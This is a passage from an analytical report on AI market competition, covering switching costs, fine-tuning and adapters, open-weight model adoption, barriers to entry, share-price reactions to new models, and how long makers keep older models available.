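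Habit is probably strongest among consumers. Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026* (2026) finds that most consumers still default to ChatGPT when they have a choice, and that the most common uses include quick answers, rewriting and translation. Several free chatbots do those jobs well, so a user who stays with ChatGPT for them may not be missing anything better. In that case, OpenAI's hold on that user is real but still largely untested.

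## Fine-tuned models and what is built on open weights

A company that has fine-tuned a model on its own examples loses more by switching models than someone who uses ChatGPT only out of habit, because the fine-tuning normally works only with the model it started from.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weights. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights using a customer's examples, such as a few thousand support questions with approved answers, so that the model's answers come closer to the approved ones. If W is one of the tables before fine-tuning, the same table afterward is W + ΔW, where ΔW is the adjustment.

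Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model and produces a file as big as the original. A method that uses fewer resources leaves the original weights, W, unchanged and stores the changes, ΔW, in a small separate file called an adapter. The adapter is small because it stores ΔW as the product of two narrow tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ΔW has 16.8 million entries, but two tables of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 have only 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. Adapters account for 94,320 of the 134,553 Qwen derivatives in *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table of models on Hugging Face.

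An adapter generally works only with the base model it was trained on, just as a list of corrections that gives only page and line numbers works only with one edition of a book. Another base model often has tables of different sizes, so the adapter won't load. Even if the sizes match, the number in each position has a different function, and adding ΔW is more likely to harm the model than improve it. However, an adapter sometimes works on a version that the maker trained further from the same weights.

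Training examples carry over best to a new model because they are ordinary text, and a customer can reuse them after changing little more than the format. They lose some value if the customer chose them to correct one model's particular mistakes. Tests carry over too, as long as the customer has its own copy. Companies that kept theirs on OpenAI's Evals platform had to move them, because OpenAI scheduled the platform to shut down on 30 November 2026. Some know-how, such as what makes a good training example, helps with any model, but knowing where one model tends to fail helps only with that model and perhaps related models.

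### Learning from use and helping a rival

Publishing a model's weights, tools and documentation makes the model easier to adapt. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines when this helps the model's maker keep its customers and when it helps a rival take them. The paper uses "fine-tuning" to also include writing prompts and connecting a model to documents and tools.

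Their model has two periods. In the first, only the incumbent maker sells a model. It chooses a fee for each unit of use, w₁, which can be high or low, and a level of openness, η₁. A customer then decides how much effort, Q₁, to put into adapting the model for its own application. A better application attracts more use, so Q₁ also measures use. The customer earns θ for each unit of use, and adapting the model costs it cQ₁²/(1 + η₁). Its most profitable choice is

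Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) / 2c.

Both a lower fee and greater openness therefore lead the customer to adapt the model more.

In the second period, an entrant offers a rival model at the low fee. The incumbent has to match that fee, and both makers are fully open by then, because neither has a later period to worry about. The customer's choice comes down to two adaptation costs. Using the model in the first period taught it things that help only with the incumbent's model family, and this divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ₁, where k is the strength of the learning. What the incumbent published in the first period also helps with the entrant's model, and this divides the cost of switching by 1 + η₁. The customer stays if

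kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

Openness affects both sides. It raises Q₁, so the customer learns more about the incumbent's model, but published configurations and tools also let the customer reuse part of its work with the rival. A lower fee raises only the left side.

One of Xu and colleagues' charts uses θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. Suppose k is 0.2 and the incumbent charges the high fee. At maximum openness, Q₁ is 3.1 and kQ₁ is 0.63, well below 1.5, so the customer leaves. If the incumbent cuts openness to 1/3, Q₁ falls to 1.7 and kQ₁ to 1/3, which is just enough to keep the customer.

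The incumbent has three strategies worth considering. In "Harvest", it charges the high fee, opens up fully and accepts losing the customer. In "Defend", it charges the high fee and is only as open as it can be without losing the customer. In "Dominate", it charges the low fee, which increases use and learning and so lets it be more open. The table gives the incumbent's total profit over both periods at three values of k.

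| k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

As learning gets stronger, the best level of openness falls sharply and then rises again. An open model can therefore come from a maker that has given up on keeping its customers or from one that is confident of keeping them.

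A law requiring full openness could backfire. An incumbent following the Dominate strategy could no longer keep the customer, so it would have no reason to charge the low fee. The higher fee could discourage so much adaptation in the first period that everyone together ended up worse off, which Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. With the values above, this happens only if k, the strength of learning, exceeds about 0.257, close to the maximum of 0.267 that their analysis covers.

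How strong the learning is in practice is an open question. Xu and colleagues give the example of coding assistants, whose makers record which suggestions programmers accept and use the record to improve how the assistants work with one model family. But a company could use much of that record to train or test a different model. Verint's experience also suggests that the learning is weak, since its old prompt worked surprisingly well on other makers' models. Xu and colleagues find that when experience carries over to a rival, the incumbent has more trouble keeping the customer and the openness trap can disappear.

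They also assume that the two models are about equally capable. If the entrant's model is clearly better, the customer may leave even when kQ₁ exceeds η₁.

An adapter creates a different kind of tie from the learning in the model, because the customer loses the adapter by moving either to a rival or to the incumbent's own next version. Once the customer has to leave the old version, the adapter gives the incumbent no advantage.

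### When a maker retires the base

Customers who fine-tune a closed model through its maker's API don't receive a copy of the fine-tuned model, so they depend on the maker to keep running it. OpenAI says it shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base models.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* has 17 entries for 23 October 2026, including six for fine-tuned models built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and the older babbage-002 and davinci-002. OpenAI recommended a newer base model for each. It recommended GPT-5.4 nano to replace GPT-4.1 nano, but on 1 October it announced that GPT-5.4 nano would shut down the following April. A customer who switched to GPT-5.4 nano as recommended would have had little more than five months before having to move again.

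GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI will let its remaining fine-tuning customers start new training jobs until 6 January, so anyone who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last day will have about a week to use the tuned model. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that only o4-mini and the GPT-4.1 models were still open to tuning, and asked whether the money spent on a tuned model would be wasted. If that list was complete, every model customers could still tune at that point will have shut down by mid-January.

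Some customers have a way to keep their fine-tuned models. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for continued access to a model after its shutdown date. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its own cloud, keeps fine-tuned versions running after the base model retires. It also extended the period in which existing customers can train new versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

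The maker of an open-weight model can charge for the next version or stop publishing weights, but it can't withdraw a copy that a company has already downloaded or the fine-tuned versions the company has built on it.

A version of an open model can therefore stay in use longer than a version of a closed one, even though its maker has a weaker hold on the customer. When a closed model is retired, its customers must test replacements by a fixed date, which gives rivals their best chance to win them over. Verint chose models from Alibaba and Amazon when it faced such a deadline. A company with its own copy of Llama has no deadline and may never look for a replacement.

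### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

Three different base models led Lambert and Brand's counts of new derivatives in a little over two years. If existing tools and earlier work tied developers to a base model, the most popular one should have kept its lead for years.

| Month | Leading base | Share of new derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mistral (France) | 57% |
| August 2024 | Meta's Llama (US) | 44% |
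| February 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen (China) | 69% |

Qwen's share was 1% in January 2024 and had settled at 40% or more by May 2025. The month Qwen passed Llama is unclear. Lambert and Brand put it as early as June 2024, but they attribute that month's figure mostly to spam and show Meta leading in the second half of the year.

Downloads changed more slowly. Qwen's cumulative total overtook Llama's in September 2025, by 325.4 million to 323.7 million, and had reached 942 million by March 2026, against Llama's 476 million. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 2.05 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 by mid-August, while Fortune (2026) gives 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. These 2026-only totals can't simply be added to Lambert and Brand's, which cover a selected list of language models and leave out some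 suspicious spikes.

In its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 4.7 times as many as from Llama. Developers had been adding 180 to 210 a day throughout the year. By 1 December the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), so the pace had not changed much. Alibaba puts the total at more than 300,000, Fortune reports, but it may be counting models on other sites or using a looser definition.

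Llama's decline is fairly good evidence against entrenchment. Meta's share of new derivatives was 44% in August 2024 and settled at around 10% over the following year or so. In December 2024, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not win developers back. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark without releasing its weights, as Xu and colleagues note, so developers who had stayed with Meta could not build on its newest model.

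Projects built on older open models seem to keep using them. In May 2026, almost two years after their release, Llama 3.1 8B (152 million downloads) and Llama 3.1 70B (22 million) were still the most downloaded models in their size classes. These are lifetime totals, which favour older models. Even so, The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that none of the 25 most-downloaded models on the site came out in 2026. Not all Qwen users have switched to newer models either. Qwen2.5 7B has had about twice as many downloads as its successor, Qwen3 8B.

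Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated test that fetches a model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that copies a model once and serves millions of people adds one. Old models may still be downloaded partly because nobody has updated the scripts that fetch them.

Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* argues that overtaking Qwen in adoption during 2026 "looks impossible overall", and the figures so far support this. Other Chinese makers have barely reduced its lead as a base for derivatives. In February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 70% of new derivatives, nearly all of them from Qwen. DeepSeek, which leads in tokens on OpenRouter, has about 7,400 derivatives in the undated table, against Qwen's 134,553.

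But much of the work built on Qwen consists of adapters, which are usually easier to train again on another base than full fine-tunes are. In the same table, which covers image generators and other kinds of models too, Google is ahead of Qwen in fully fine-tuned models, by 32,433 to 28,908. Qwen leads overall because it has so many adapters.

Newcomers can still overtake established open models. OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, years after its previous open language model. By May 2026, the smaller one had 68 million downloads and the larger one 38 million, the most in their size classes. Qwen's most downloaded models in those classes had 38 million and 4.4 million, respectively. Qwen has not yet had to defend its lead with a clearly inferior model, as Meta did, so nobody knows how many developers would stay if it did.

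### American companies and Chinese models

In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives warned in a report that American companies could become dependent on Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairmen's foreword compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment.

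Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports a warning that removing the models once they become established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, however, the chairmen use "years" for the general pattern of foreign technology that has spread through American networks. For AI models, they write that tracing derivatives is far harder than finding a piece of equipment and that replacing them "can take months of work".

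The companies' evidence suggests that replacing a model takes months rather than years. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that one of them, which was part of a larger system, would take six months to replace, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had an interest in telling Congress that it could stop using the models easily, so its six-month estimate is probably not too high.

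Airbnb may be more deeply committed to its base model. It runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. To switch to another base model, Airbnb would have to repeat the customisation and test it again at that scale. But it presumably still has the support records, which are the hardest part for anyone else to reproduce.

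Neither company had a contract with a Chinese maker or had paid one. Those makers therefore have no fee to raise on a model that Airbnb already has, so they lack the usual means of exploiting a captive customer. The chairmen point out that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Either could make the next version expensive or unavailable. A company that found the new terms too harsh could keep using its old copy while it adapted a rival's model.

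The concern about tracing is more convincing. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding application, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base from Moonshot, and this became public only when an independent developer recognised the base. A company that buys software containing such a model may not know that it has anything to replace. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models in a product. Without one, removing Chinese models from the whole economy could well take years, mostly because finding them would take so long.

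### Whether fine-tuning matters less now

A company may fine-tune a model because the general one can't do the job, or because the tuned one does it more cheaply. The first reason weakens as general models improve, and the second can weaken as their prices fall.

Suppose a firm makes 1 million requests a month and, instead of fine-tuning, puts 3,000 tokens of instructions and examples in each one. At $0.50 per million tokens, the extra text costs $18,000 a year. If a tuned model needs none of it and costs $10,000 a year to train and test, the firm should fine-tune. If the token price falls to $0.10 per million, the text costs only $3,600 a year and the firm should stop fine-tuning, even though it works as well as before. A firm with 100 times the traffic would save money by fine-tuning at either price.

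The case weakens further when base models are replaced often, because the firm has to pay for training again each time and, as Kim found, usually has to change far more code than a firm that only sends prompts.

OpenAI has been closing its fine-tuning service in stages. It shut out new customers in May 2026 and inactive ones in July, and the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* quotes an email from the company saying that it is winding the service down. Demand may have been falling, or OpenAI may have had better uses for its computing power or found it awkward to keep old base models running for a few customers. Microsoft's decision to extend the same service suggests that some demand remains, but its announcement mentions only hundreds of customers for the two most popular models.

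Fine-tuning of open models has not declined. The number of new Qwen derivatives per day stayed roughly level in 2026, but the use of AI models grew many times over, so fine-tuned models may well account for a smaller share of total use. Many of these derivatives are probably hobby projects or experiments, and the number of files doesn't measure how much they are used.

Among businesses, fine-tuning seems to be concentrating in companies like Airbnb and Anysphere, which have enough traffic to justify the cost of training and enough engineers to repeat it. For most other customers, a good prompt and a newer general model are probably enough, and that setup makes it much easier to switch to another developer.

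## Whether the leading companies are protected from new entrants

Customers who can easily switch developers still need a good rival to switch to. Since 2023, 18 models have held the record on Epoch AI's scale, all from three companies. Something may be keeping other companies out, or these three may have been better at making models.

### The case for a natural monopoly

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. One reason they gave is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, while answering one more request costs very little. If training costs $100 million, it adds $10 to the cost of every million tokens when the model handles 10 trillion tokens, but only 10 cents when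 it handles 1,000 trillion. A newcomer with few customers therefore has a much higher average cost. An established company can also spread the cost over many kinds of work, because the same model can plan holidays and check code.

Newcomers also need scarce chips, data and skilled researchers, and the early companies have already secured their supply. Makers can strengthen their position further by combining with their suppliers or with businesses that sell to the final customer (vertical integration). A maker allied with a cloud company gets computing power during a shortage, and one whose model comes with popular office software reaches users that a newcomer can't. A newcomer may then have to enter several businesses at once.

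Vipra and Korinek concluded that a few companies would dominate the frontier while many competed to make weaker models, for which chips and engineers are easier to find.

In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. Fourteen months later, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described a very different market. Sixteen companies had passed the original GPT-4 on Arena's leaderboard, and OpenAI's best model was expected to win only 57.7% of its matchups against the fourth-placed company's best model. Prices barely seemed to cover the cost of running the models.

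Korinek and Vipra still thought concentration could come later. If prices cover only running costs, companies don't recover the cost of training, so either prices rise or some leave the market. Online platforms went through years of losses before a few survivors began to earn large profits.

The number of makers that can survive depends on whether development costs grow faster than the market. Suppose customers spend $60 billion a year on models, half is left after running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each maker $5 billion a year. The remaining $30 billion can support six makers. If development costs triple while customer spending doubles, there is room for four. If customer spending quadruples instead, there is room for eight. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier training had roughly tripled every year, and they leave open whether revenue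 will keep up.

Companies replace their models quickly, which raises the cost of entry. No company can train one excellent model and earn money from it for a decade, so a newcomer has to be able to pay for a series of them.

### Whether training is still so expensive

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training needs.

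If a rented Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $140 million. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of over $100 million for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. The computing bill for many of 2026's Claude models may therefore have been no higher than GPT-4's, and plenty of companies could afford it.

The largest models may cost more. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov points out that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have exceeded 10²⁶. Claude Fable 5 took Epoch AI's record. The figure also covers only the training of the released models, not failed experiments or researchers' salaries, which can cost a great deal.

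McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. A newcomer without those algorithms would need more computing power to get the same result. The barrier to entry may therefore have shifted from owning enough chips to knowing how to train efficiently, though McCandlish still considers computing power essential to AI research.

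DeepSeek reported a still lower cost for a single model. It said computing cost $5.6 million for R1's base model and $294,000 for the later reinforcement learning, whereas Stanford's AI Index estimated $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B. Taboga notes that the base-model figure excludes earlier research and that analysts have disputed DeepSeek's claims. Even if the true cost was several times higher, a company little known outside the industry could afford to train one good model.

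Know-how protects a maker only while it stays secret. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and design in 2023, citing both competition and safety. In an extension of their two-period model, Xu and colleagues show how withholding information could keep a rival out altogether. The rival must pay a fixed cost to enter, and it can earn more if the incumbent is more open, because customers can switch more easily. If the entry cost is very low, the rival enters anyway, and if it is very high, the rival stays out even when the incumbent publishes everything. In between, the incumbent can limit what it publishes just enough to make entry unprofitable, then charge the monopoly price. Nobody has tested whether makers do this, and they also have ordinary reasons to keep a model's design secret.

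### Chips, money, people and data

Moonshot's experience in July 2026 is good evidence that chips are a barrier to new entrants. Its Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, but within days the company had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them all. Kimi K3 also produced 33 tokens a second, against 73 for Claude Fable 5, although Kimi K3's great size may explain some of the difference.

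Money also affects whether new entrants can compete. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a well-funded AI startup, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra connect these deals to the rising cost of staying at the frontier. In October 2024, OpenAI asked investors in its $6.6 billion funding round not to back its competitors. Its rivals were still able to raise money, and Amazon has since held stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

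Researchers take years to train, so a newcomer usually has to pay a premium to hire them from a leading company. But those researchers can leave together and take their knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now OpenAI's strongest competitor.

User data has the weakest support as a barrier to entry. In theory, a popular model collects more conversations, improves by learning from them and becomes more popular still. Korinek and Vipra accept that this happens but say it isn't the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that the effect can favour a company that is behind, if each additional conversation improves a model less than the one before. ChatGPT has had the most users since 2022, yet OpenAI has lost first place several times to companies with far fewer users.

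Public data may be harder for newcomers to get than it was for the first companies, since 79% of American news sites in one count had blocked OpenAI's web crawler. Developers can partly compensate by generating training text with other models, but this requires more computing power.

### Bundling with office software and cloud services

In 2023, Microsoft and Google each priced the AI features in their office software at $30 per user per month. An office that already has Word or Gmail doesn't need to find a new supplier, and a startup would struggle to match that convenience. At the end of that year, ChatGPT had 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft's own products had 30%.

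Both ran on OpenAI's models, so bundling protected Microsoft's hold on its customers more than OpenAI's. Microsoft later began selling Claude on Azure as well. Taboga compares this with Microsoft's shift from fighting Linux, the free, open-source operating system, to selling it on its cloud. A company that controls distribution can profit from whichever model its customers prefer.

Google makes both Gemini and the products it comes with, so bundling should help Google more directly. It probably does help Google reach people, as Gemini's billion monthly users suggest, but there is less evidence that it keeps them paying. In the American card records, Google retained a smaller share of its subscribers for a year than OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI did. The proper test would be to compare similar customers with and without the bundle, but no published study has done this.

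A maker could also use its model to hold back companies that build on it. Anthropic sells Claude to developers of coding tools and competes with them through Claude Code. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) formally models this kind of conflict, with a single supplier of model access that also sells its own application and can disadvantage competitors without raising the price they pay. The paper defends the strong assumption of a single supplier by pointing to switching costs, but accepts that routing software may lower them. Anysphere, whose Cursor competes with Claude Code, found an alternative by building its own model on Moonshot's open weights.

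### AI that speeds up its maker's research

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the company with the best model uses it to develop the next one faster and so extends its lead. If the loop were strong enough, it could turn a lead of a few weeks into a lasting monopoly.

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026)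 gives the baseline period as March 2024 to October 2025.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

AI's part in it is also disputed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the computing power used for experiments. In one of the models Tadepalli uses,

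progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles research labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. To double the pace, the company has to double its research compute too. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration when growth in research compute is included. In that case, a company with an excellent model but few chips would gain much less from using its model to help develop better ones than a company that also had many chips.

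Faster research at one company also doesn't mean that its lead is growing. If every maker's research doubles in speed, a rival that was six months behind is only three months behind, because it covers the same distance in half the time. The loop protects the leader only if it speeds up the leader more than everyone else. Google briefly took first place on the Intelligence Index in October 2026, during the period METR was studying, so Anthropic's competitors could still catch up with it at that point. The loop is recent, though, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from getting stronger over the next year.

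### Who has managed to enter

The number of companies with closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, but the total number of model makers rose from 43 to 85 over the whole year. By December, 75 of them made open-weight models. The number of companies hosting models grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90. Demirer and colleagues take the steady count of closed makers as a sign of a maturing market in which newcomers have less to gain.

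The count is cumulative, so it can't fall when a company stops competing. It shows that no new closed maker appeared in those eight months, but not that all ten were still competing. Each maker also seems to belong to only one group, since ten and 75 add up to the total. An open-weight maker that began selling a closed model would therefore not count as a new closed maker. A tiny laboratory also counts as much as DeepSeek.

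Publishing a model's weights may be the easier way for a newcomer to enter the market, because dozens of hosting companies can then buy the chips and find the customers. Meta had a similar reason for publishing Llama in 2023. According to Korinek and Vipra, the model was too weak to sell against the leading ones.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, entered with a closed model. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model put it third among the companies on Arena. Korinek and Vipra take this as proof that the frontier is open to anyone willing to spend enough. Few founders can spend as much as Musk, however, and xAI could also use data from his social network, X. Entering didn't guarantee a lasting position either. xAI had the most-used model on OpenRouter in late 2025 and was a minor presence there a year later, even as it gained business customers elsewhere.

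DeepSeek is stronger evidence against the barriers to entry. It had financial backing from the Chinese hedge fund that owns it, but no office software, cloud business or large existing user base. In January 2025 it charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Nearly two years later it was still the leading model developer on OpenRouter by token volume, though it earned far less per token than its American competitors.

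Moonshot tried to compete near the top of the market with Kimi K3, charging $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Kimi K3 used so many tokens that running the Intelligence Index on it cost only 29% less than on Sol ($2,437 against $3,443). A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which surpassed Kimi K3. Some commentators think American companies hold back finished models to release when a rival does well, but no public evidence confirms this.

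These companies may have relied on the leaders' models to catch up. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese maker, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. A company can train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for Kimi K3.

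Taboga doubts that copying answers is enough for long tasks. If a copied model has a 1% chance of departing from the original's path at each step, it has a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 10 steps and an 87% chance in 200. The original learned to recover from its own mistakes, but the copy trained mostly on examples that don't contain the mistakes it makes. Still, Kimi K3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects, so if Moonshot did rely on distillation, the weakness wasn't severe enough to keep it from the frontier.

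All three newcomers got close to the best models, though none of them has held Epoch AI's record. Their progress is hard to reconcile with a strict natural monopoly.

### What share prices reveal

Taboga's October 2026 study compares how financial markets reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. If investors thought the established companies were well protected, a strong new competitor should have lowered those companies' value only slightly.

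The study measures the change in closing price from the first day of a short period to the last. For R1, released on 20 January 2025, the period runs from 24 to 27 January because prices moved mainly after analysts had studied the model. A weekend fell in between, so the change covers one day of trading. For Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, the period runs from 15 to 17 July and the change covers two days of trading.

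| Change in price | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI, futures | No figure | −5.0% |
| Anthropic, futures | No figure | −1.8% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | No figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |

The Nasdaq 100 fell by almost the same amount after R1 as after Kimi K3, but different companies lost the most. R1 seemed to show that good models needed fewer chips, which was bad news for Nvidia. Kimi K3 was neither very cheap nor unusually efficient, and the heaviest losses fell on other Chinese AI companies. Zhipu had made the highest-scoring open-weight model until Kimi K3 overtook it. Taboga concludes that companies with their own distribution, infrastructure and customer relationships are better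 protected than those that mainly sell a model.

Alibaba's small loss is weak evidence for that conclusion. If its AI models made up 3% of the company's value and lost 35% of their worth, as Zhipu did, Alibaba's shares would fall by only about 1%. A large company's share price can hardly move on such news, whether or not its AI business is protected.

OpenAI and Anthropic are a better comparison with Zhipu because AI is their whole business. They lost much less value, but neither was listed on a stock exchange, so the figures come from futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few trades can move the price.

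Taboga doesn't treat any of these changes as the effect of a model release. Companies were reporting their earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip stocks as the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. So the effect of Kimi K3 could have been smaller or larger than the recorded losses.

Share prices also reflect what investors expect to earn, which is different from whether customers stay. A company could keep every customer and still lose value if a new competitor forced it to cut prices. Investors can be wrong too. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day after R1's release, but its quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

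## Retiring older models and whether they were safer

Customers can use a closed model only as long as its maker keeps running it. Makers regularly withdraw versions that people still use and like. The replacement usually scores higher on benchmarks, but it isn't necessarily safer.

### Why makers withdraw models

A model can answer requests only while its weights are in the memory of working chips, which then have little room for other models. Suppose a version needs 16 chips that cost $2 an hour each. One copy costs about $280,000 a year, whether it handles one request a day or thousands. At that price, a maker could keep one copy of each of 30 old versions running for $8.4 million a year, which a large AI company could easily afford.

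But a single copy is slow at busy times and stops working if a chip fails, so a dependable service needs several. Each time engineers change the software that runs the models, they also have to check that every old version still works. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number on offer. When chips are scarce, a maker may have to turn away new customers, as Moonshot did after releasing Kimi K3, and losing their business may be the bigger cost.

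OpenAI gave a similar reason when it announced in May 2026 that it would remove o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT. It said few people used them and that removing them would help it serve its newer models, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's notices.

### How long models last

The dates in the table come from the makers' own notices and from endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long companies support their software.

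| Model | Service | Release | Withdrawal | Time available | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | API | March 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 43 months | 184 days |
| Claude Opus 3 | API | March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months | 189 days |
| GPT-4o | API | May 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 32 months | 92 days |
| GPT-5 | API | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 183 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | API | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
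| Claude Opus 4.5 | API | November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 14 months | 60 days |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 21 months | 15 days |
| GPT-5.5 | ChatGPT | 23 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 174 days | About 4 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ChatGPT | 9 July 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | 167 days | 30 days |

API customers usually keep access to a model much longer than people who use the chat application. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT after less than six months, but by late November it had not set a date for removing the model from the API. GPT-5.1 lasted only four months in ChatGPT, but its API version is due to run until April 2027.

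Lifetimes on the API seem to be getting shorter, but the table exaggerates the trend because a recent model has a known lifetime only if its maker has already decided to withdraw it. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, still has no shutdown date, so it will outlast some of its contemporaries.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets the earliest retirement date for most of the company's current models at one year after release. Anthropic may keep a model available after that date. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, passed its earliest date in October 2026 and remains fully supported.

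Models stay available far longer than they stay in the lead. Claude Opus 3 held Epoch AI's record for 40 days but remained on the API for 22 months, so a customer could have kept using it for most of two years despite newer releases. Retirement therefore can't explain most of the rapid turnover on OpenRouter, where users often leave within weeks of a new release. But it does limit how long any closed version can remain entrenched. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey of January 2026, three quarters of Anthropic's large customers were running Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 in November 2026 and will retire Opus 4.5 in January 2027.

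Makers differ in how much notice they give customers before retiring a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public models. It once gave about six months, as with Opus 3, but every notice since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, and says it may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It can also give less notice for safety or legal reasons.

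OpenAI gave API customers three months' notice for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that this is half the notice OpenAI promises in its policy, and that OpenAI gave no reason. The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token but by default reasons before answering, which can make an application slower and more expensive to run.

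A sixty-day deadline is short for a customer that tests as carefully as Lindy or Verint did. It could push more customers to switch without testing, as many developers in Kim's sample seem to have done.

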